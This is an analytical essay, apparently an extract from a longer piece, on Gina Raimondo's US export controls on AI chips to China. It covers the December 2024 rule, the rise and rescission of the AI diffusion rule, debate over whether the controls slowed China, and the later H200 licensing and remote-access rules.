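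Raimondo returned to the military reasoning in a January 2025 Marketplace interview, *Outgoing Commerce chief*. She described telling companies that they couldn't sell a product because China would use it to modernise its military "and use it against Americans". She said she was comfortable annoying them, but had also learned that officials needed a lot of help from industry deciding where to draw the line, because the technology was so complicated.

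She also told Marketplace that if a Japanese, Korean or German company can sell China a product that American companies can't, the control does nothing except cost Americans revenue. She said the United States had worked with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands to align their controls. She wanted controls to be "as narrow as possible", only as broad as security required.

When the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, it acted first and alone. BIS described the chip restriction as "unilateral" and said it would adopt a multilateral version if other governments agreed to one. Acting alone was less risky for AI chips than for most goods, since Nvidia had about 90 percent of the GPU market and Chinese buyers had few other suppliers. It was riskier for chipmaking equipment, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan.

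### The December 2024 rule

On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to what China would need to make its own AI chips. Its *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment and three types of software tool, and the addition of 140 organisations to the Entity List, including chip factories, toolmakers and investment companies.

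The most important item for AI was high-bandwidth memory. An AI processor spends much of its time waiting for data, and this memory, which sits in stacks right beside the processor, supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. A Chinese company that could make a good processor would still need memory to go with it. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* gives the threshold for restriction as more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre.

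BIS also claimed power over some equipment made abroad. Foreign machines on its list could come under American rules if they contained any American chips and the seller knew they were going to China. This was one way to keep foreign rivals from making the sales instead, though it was less friendly than the cooperation Raimondo described to Marketplace.

Raimondo called the package the culmination of a "targeted approach" and said no administration had been tougher in using export controls against China's military modernisation. The department's slogan for this approach was "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies.

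John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, thought the controls had gaps. In a letter to Raimondo two days later, published by the Select Committee on the CCP (2024), he welcomed the memory controls and the listing of some factories linked to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, but objected that BIS was writing different rules for individual factories. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, faced a presumption of denial at its Beijing plant, while its Shanghai plant could still get equipment for 200-millimetre wafers and its Shenzhen plant was under a third policy.

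Moolenaar was also worried about neighboring factories. He said the rule let American companies keep shipping advanced technology to listed plants that were connected to unlisted ones by a bridge or tunnel. SMIC had reportedly used such a bridge to connect a plant under strict licensing to one under looser rules. BIS also had not listed CXMT, a Chinese company that was on its way to making the type of memory BIS had just restricted. Moolenaar suspected that industry had influenced the rule.

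Raimondo's principle of narrow controls explains part of this. Factories mostly use 200-millimetre wafers for older kinds of chip, so letting SMIC buy equipment for those wafers fits a policy aimed at the most advanced chips. The principle doesn't explain the bridges, or why BIS would restrict a type of memory but leave out a Chinese company preparing to make it.

China's government objected to the controls, having long maintained that the United States uses security as a pretext to contain China's development. BIS denied any such broad aim, and one of its officials said in the announcement that the department wanted to avoid "unduly interfering" with trade in technology. But the announcement also gave two objectives: to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair its efforts to build its own semiconductor industry. BIS had military reasons for the second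 objective, and they may well be good ones, but Beijing's description is at least partly right because that objective is to hold back an entire industry, not just weapons development.

### The AI diffusion rule

The last and broadest of her rules came on 13 January 2025. Restricting sales to China does little if a company in a third country can buy the chips and pass them on, or let Chinese developers use them remotely. The "AI diffusion" rule, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), dealt with this by controlling how many advanced chips went almost anywhere. It put countries into three groups:

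- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence, provided the buyer promised not to help outsiders train the most advanced closed models.
- Most other countries needed licences. Officials would normally approve them until the country reached its allocation, and then refuse. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) notes that Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel were in this group.
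- China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial.

The country allocations used total processing performance, the same measure as the 2023 rule. Small orders didn't count towards them. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could order up to 26.9 million points a year without a licence, equal to about 5,400 A100s or 1,700 of the more powerful GPUs then on sale.

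Large cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. An American company with this authorisation had to keep at least half of its controlled computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside the group of allies. The rule also restricted exports of model weights for the first time. This restriction covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold from Biden's executive order, and exempted models whose weights anyone could download.

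Raimondo told reporters that adversaries could use AI "to run nuclear simulations, develop bioweapons, and advance their militaries", according to NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech*. She wanted to keep the most advanced technology from them while sharing its benefits with partners.

Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" drafted in secret, and said it would control technology found in gaming PCs and weaken American companies without making anyone safer. Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association said the rule was "rushed" and lacked "any meaningful input from industry". Raimondo said her department had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said agencies had worked on it for eight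 months and taken account of what companies told them. These accounts don't strictly contradict each other, since officials can consult companies and still ignore most of what they hear.

Nvidia's point about gaming PCs was weak, because the allowance for small orders covered far more than any gamer would buy. The objection about lost markets was more serious. A Swiss or Polish customer who couldn't be sure of getting American chips in two years had a reason to look for another supplier, and Chinese companies hoped to become one. The rule also fit poorly with what Raimondo told Marketplace the same week, that controls should be as narrow as possible. She could answer that they had to be broad enough to work, and that earlier, narrower rules had let chips through. That is a reasonable defence of licensing in third countries, but a weaker one for capping the number of chips Switzerland could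 buy.

She defended the rule modestly on the press call, saying "This is very hard, and no rule is perfect," and she expected the next administration to change it after a 120-day comment period. When reporters asked about the timing, another official said that American models were only six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones. Waiting would also have given buyers time to stockpile, as Huawei had done before earlier controls.

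The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The department told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. On the same day it warned companies about the diversion of American chips to China, which Raimondo's rule had tried to prevent.

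## Did the controls work, and did she change her mind?

Three weeks before she announced the diffusion rule, Raimondo told the Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand." She had spent more than two years keeping advanced chips out of China, so it sounded as though she had given up on her own policy. Mostly she hadn't. The remark contradicts the controls only if one runs together three different claims:

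- the United States should deny China particular chips;
- denying China those chips slows it down;
- slowing China down is enough to keep the United States ahead.

Raimondo has consistently defended denying China the chips, and has said more than once that it slows the country down. She never said it was enough in her main statements from 2023 to 2026.

### Beijing and the Huawei phone

Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, between her first chip rule and her second. Chinese leaders asked her to relax the controls, and she refused. *Gina Raimondo's double message to China* (McDonald, 2023) reports that she also told them "We do not seek to decouple", meaning the United States did not want to cut economic ties with China.

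While Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released a smartphone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. American officials took the timing as a boast that the controls weren't working. The chip was "7-nanometre", the name of a manufacturing generation (smaller numbers are newer). Phones aren't used to train AI models, but a factory that can make phone chips this way can also make AI processors, so the boast had some basis.

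In April 2024 Raimondo told the CBS programme 60 Minutes that Huawei's 7-nanometer chip was "years behind what we have". Hawkins and Diaz (2024), in *Huawei's 7-nanometer chip breakthrough is 'years behind what we have'*, report that she counted the gap as a success for the Biden administration. That doesn't quite follow, because China was also behind before 2022, and the size of the gap doesn't show how much of it the controls caused.

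The first Trump administration also deserves some of the credit. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Raimondo, told The Wire China that Trump's officials had stopped China from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines.

### "A fool's errand"

The Journal interview appeared in print on 23 December 2024. Ward and Fitch (2024), in *Raimondo*, quote her as saying that the CHIPS Act "matters more than export controls." They also paraphrase her as saying that efforts to restrict China's access to technology haven't held back its progress. The paraphrase goes further than anything they quote.

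Nenni's post *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'* reproduces a longer text of the article. In it, the reporters say she still thought it important to keep sensitive technology from Beijing but saw export controls as little more than "speed bumps", the only two words of hers quoted in that sentence. She went on, "We have to run faster, out innovate them." She was also still unimpressed by Huawei, saying, "It's not a very good phone."

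Three weeks later, Kai Ryssdal of Marketplace asked her what she had meant. She said there was no doubt that the controls had "meaningfully slowed China's advancement in making leading-edge semiconductors". She compared them to tugging on a rival's shirt in a race, which slows the other runner a little, but said that "fundamentally, you have to outrun them."

| Occasion | Deny China particular chips? | Does it slow China? | Is it enough to stay ahead? |
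|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, August 2023 | Yes: refused to relax the controls | – | – |
| 60 Minutes, April 2024 | – | Yes: took Huawei's lag as a success | – |
| Wall Street Journal, December 2024 | Yes, in the reporters' paraphrase | Somewhat: "speed bumps" | No |
| Marketplace, January 2025 | Yes | Yes: "meaningfully slowed" | No |
| Council on Foreign Relations, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |

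### Did she shift?

The best evidence that she changed her mind is that her own department listed impairing China's chip industry among the aims of its December 2024 controls, three weeks before the Journal interview. That is plainly an attempt to hold China back. Her tone also changed. At the Reagan Forum in 2023 she said that China could not be allowed to get these chips, "Period", and in April 2024 she was pointing to the technology gap as a success. By December 2024 she was calling the controls speed bumps. On this reading, her Marketplace answer was an attempt to repair the damage in the same week that she had a huge new export rule to defend.

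However, comparing the controls to a speed bump suggests that they do slow China down, and Raimondo used the same comparison on Marketplace when she said they were effective. Well before the Journal interview, she also expected the controls to lose their force. In 2023 she told chip executives that China would design their companies out of its market.

Estevez gives the same account. Asked about "fool's errand", he said he and Raimondo both believed the controls would be effective for only a limited time, because China would spend heavily to get round them. He said a control has no further use once China can make something as good as the restricted product. He is defending his own work, but his explanation fits what Raimondo had said before.

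She most likely changed her emphasis and kept her position. She had a reason to promote the CHIPS Act that December, since Trump had called it "so bad" in October and was about to take office. Still, the remark was careless. It fits her policy of denying China the very best chips while the United States moves ahead, but it fits badly with her other policy of impairing a whole industry.

### What she has said since leaving office

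Raimondo co-chaired the Council on Foreign Relations task force with Justin Muzinich, a Treasury official in Trump's first term, and Jim Taiclet, the head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin. Its report, *U.S. Economic Security* (Muzinich, Raimondo and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about investment and supply chains in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology, and proposes an economic security centre at the Commerce Department. Members endorsed the report's general thrust but not necessarily every finding, so it is a weaker guide to her views than what she said at the launch.

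CFR (2025) published an uncorrected transcript of that event, held on 13 November 2025. The Trump administration had decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, and officials had argued that the sales would slow China's work on its own chips. Carmem Domingues, a former White House AI adviser, asked whether that argument was a fallacy.

In her reply, Raimondo said that trying to beat China by holding it back "is not a winning strategy", but that the United States should still deny China cutting-edge technology its military could use. "I believe, then, I believe now, we have better, more sophisticated chips," she said, adding that China shouldn't have them. She didn't mention the H20. Later in the discussion she spoke of using export controls "to slow down China" and of easing the rules for allies who want to invest in America.

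She also admitted, "I'm certain we didn't get it right every time." She gave no examples, but her former colleagues have. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and China in Biden's White House, thinks leaving the H20 unrestricted was an oversight. Estevez says he "wasn't a big fan" of parts of the diffusion rule, though he liked its security requirements for data centres. Her admission could refer to controls that were too loose, as with the H20, or too broad, as with the diffusion rule.

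In her McKinsey interview, Raimondo says that America would be "foolish" to let China have cutting-edge technology it could use militarily. But she also says that "diffusion is the way to win in tech", meaning that as many people as possible should use American chips, data centres and models. She therefore thinks controls should be "precision strikes" on the most sophisticated chips and the machines that make them. She called this the hardest part of her job, understandably, since blocking chip sales also turned customers away from American technology.

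By July 2026 diffusion had become her main theme. In One Decision's *US-China AI Race (ft Gina Raimondo), Kyiv Shakeup, Kash to Moscow* (2026), a podcast interview, she said that the United States had better chips and more capable models, but that China was "way ahead" in getting people to use AI. Asked who was winning overall, she eventually said, "I don't know. It's complicated." She didn't discuss chip controls. She repeated that she did not want decoupling, and called for "managed competition", including an agreement with China on AI safety, cybersecurity and bioterrorism.

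### Did the controls slow China?

The controls almost certainly slowed China's chipmaking. Estevez says China has not reached parity on advanced chips, and "definitely not" on the equipment for making them. Chinese developers have to link together larger numbers of weaker chips, with poorer software, which costs more and uses more electricity. He also says Huawei's chips are more useful for running a finished model than for training one, which is harder.

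Estimates of China's chip output are rough. In CFR's 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, McGuire estimated off the cuff that the Nvidia H200 sales then under discussion could give China about as much computing power as its own factories could produce in a year. He said this depended on how many China ordered. House members opposed to the H200 sales wrote in a January 2026 letter, released by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026), that China could not make the advanced chips its AI industry needed.

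By August 2026, though, Chinese chips dominated the Chinese market, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Chinese companies had little else to buy, because Washington and Beijing had both been keeping Nvidia's better chips out. The dominance of Chinese chips therefore doesn't mean they are as good as Nvidia's.

CSIS's *Export Controls* argues that the controls led China to speed up its drive to make its own chips, which is one of the sceptics' main complaints. Estevez replies that China published its plan for self-sufficiency in 2015 and would have carried it out anyway. He is right about the plan, but that doesn't settle how fast China would have moved without the controls. Chinese AI companies that once bought from Nvidia now have to buy from Huawei and others, and that money pays for the next generation of Chinese chips. The controls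 probably held back what China can make today and also gave it more reason to catch up.

### The gap between the models

The case for the controls is weaker when it comes to AI models. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the CFR podcast, supported the policy in 2022 and wrote a long essay for the Washington Post saying so. He began to doubt it in early 2025, when DeepSeek released a strong model after more than two years of controls. He now puts Chinese models three to six months behind American ones and thinks a lead that short doesn't matter much. He argues that how quickly a country builds AI into its businesses and military may matter more, which is close to what Raimondo said in July.

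McGuire agrees that how AI is applied matters, but says nobody could overcome an 18-to-24-month lead that way. He expects the controls to have more effect as training gets more expensive. A state-backed effort could afford a model like DeepSeek's, which he says may really have cost about $500 million, but each new generation needs far more chips. He also points out that Chinese AI companies themselves keep saying they are short of computing power.

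So far the trend doesn't clearly support him. In January 2025 a Biden official put the American lead at six to 18 months, and Mallaby's figure a year or so later is shorter. But both figures are guesses, and The Wire China's interviewer suggested to Estevez that the gap might have widened again recently. We also can't judge from the models what China can do without American chips, because Chinese developers have had the A800, the H800 and the H20, as well as chips they smuggled or rented.

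### Smuggling and renting

A letter from the Senate Banking Committee cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved $1 billion worth of Nvidia's AI chips to China after Trump tightened the controls in 2025. If each chip cost around $30,000, that is about 33,000 chips, enough for a large training cluster. But Estevez doubts that smuggling can supply the volume China needs, describing it as "a little drip here, a little drip there." BIS has only about 175 enforcement agents to stop it, and three export officers in mainland China and Hong Kong.

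McGuire was more worried about Chinese companies renting chips abroad that they couldn't legally buy, a loophole that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* describes. He said on the podcast that DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud without anyone breaking the law. Mallaby asked whether this loophole was bigger than the controls themselves, and McGuire more or less conceded that by then it was. He countered that the United States can cut off access to a rented chip but can't take back one it has sold. That only helps if the cloud company knows who its customer is.

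### Which chips can China buy now?

The Trump administration first tightened Raimondo's controls, then made them much looser than she had left them. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Quartz's *Nvidia celebrated its return to China* quotes Lutnick, her successor, as saying that China would get only Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and that "we want to keep having the Chinese use the American technology stack".

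In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. The H200's total processing performance is about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which Raimondo's strictest controls began and almost seven times that of the H20. Estevez says he would not have allowed the sales. The decision did not cover Blackwell, Nvidia's newer and faster generation.

In January 2026, BIS set conditions for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Nvidia must keep enough chips available for American customers, and a third party must review the H200s before they ship, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday.

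Very few H200 chips reached China at first. In February a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who now runs BIS, still called the exports "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By mid-August the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

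American licences were not the main obstacle. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November that the Commerce Department had approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But Beijing was deciding on imports case by case, and James reports that ByteDance and Tencent had to keep most of their H200 allowance outside the mainland.

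Lutnick wanted to sell China good chips so that it would keep depending on America, but Beijing is limiting the purchases, apparently to avoid that dependence. Raimondo's prediction that China would design American companies out of its market seems more plausible now than it did in 2023.

As of late November 2026, a Chinese company can buy an H200 if the Commerce Department licenses the sale, the chip passes its review, and the Chinese government allows the import. The US government also allows H20 sales to China again.

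### Megaspeed and the rule on remote access

Renting became harder in November 2026. By then, the Justice Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, had diverted restricted Nvidia chips to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that the company was still not on the Entity List on 10 November. House Democrats asked for records of how officials had handled the case.

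BIS put a new rule into force on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance (about 760 H200s). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned.

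Oddly, BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

The same rule formally removed most of Raimondo's diffusion rule, which was still in the regulations but not enforced. Her rule was also meant to close the rental loophole, but through much broader restrictions. In the 18 months between the two rules, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips abroad fairly freely. The new rule is narrower and easier to defend, since it doesn't restrict Switzerland or Poland.

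On 23 November BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other organisations in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips. Megaspeed had previously denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Shilov thinks the listing may still let weaker chips through (*US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, 2026). Data centres already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.
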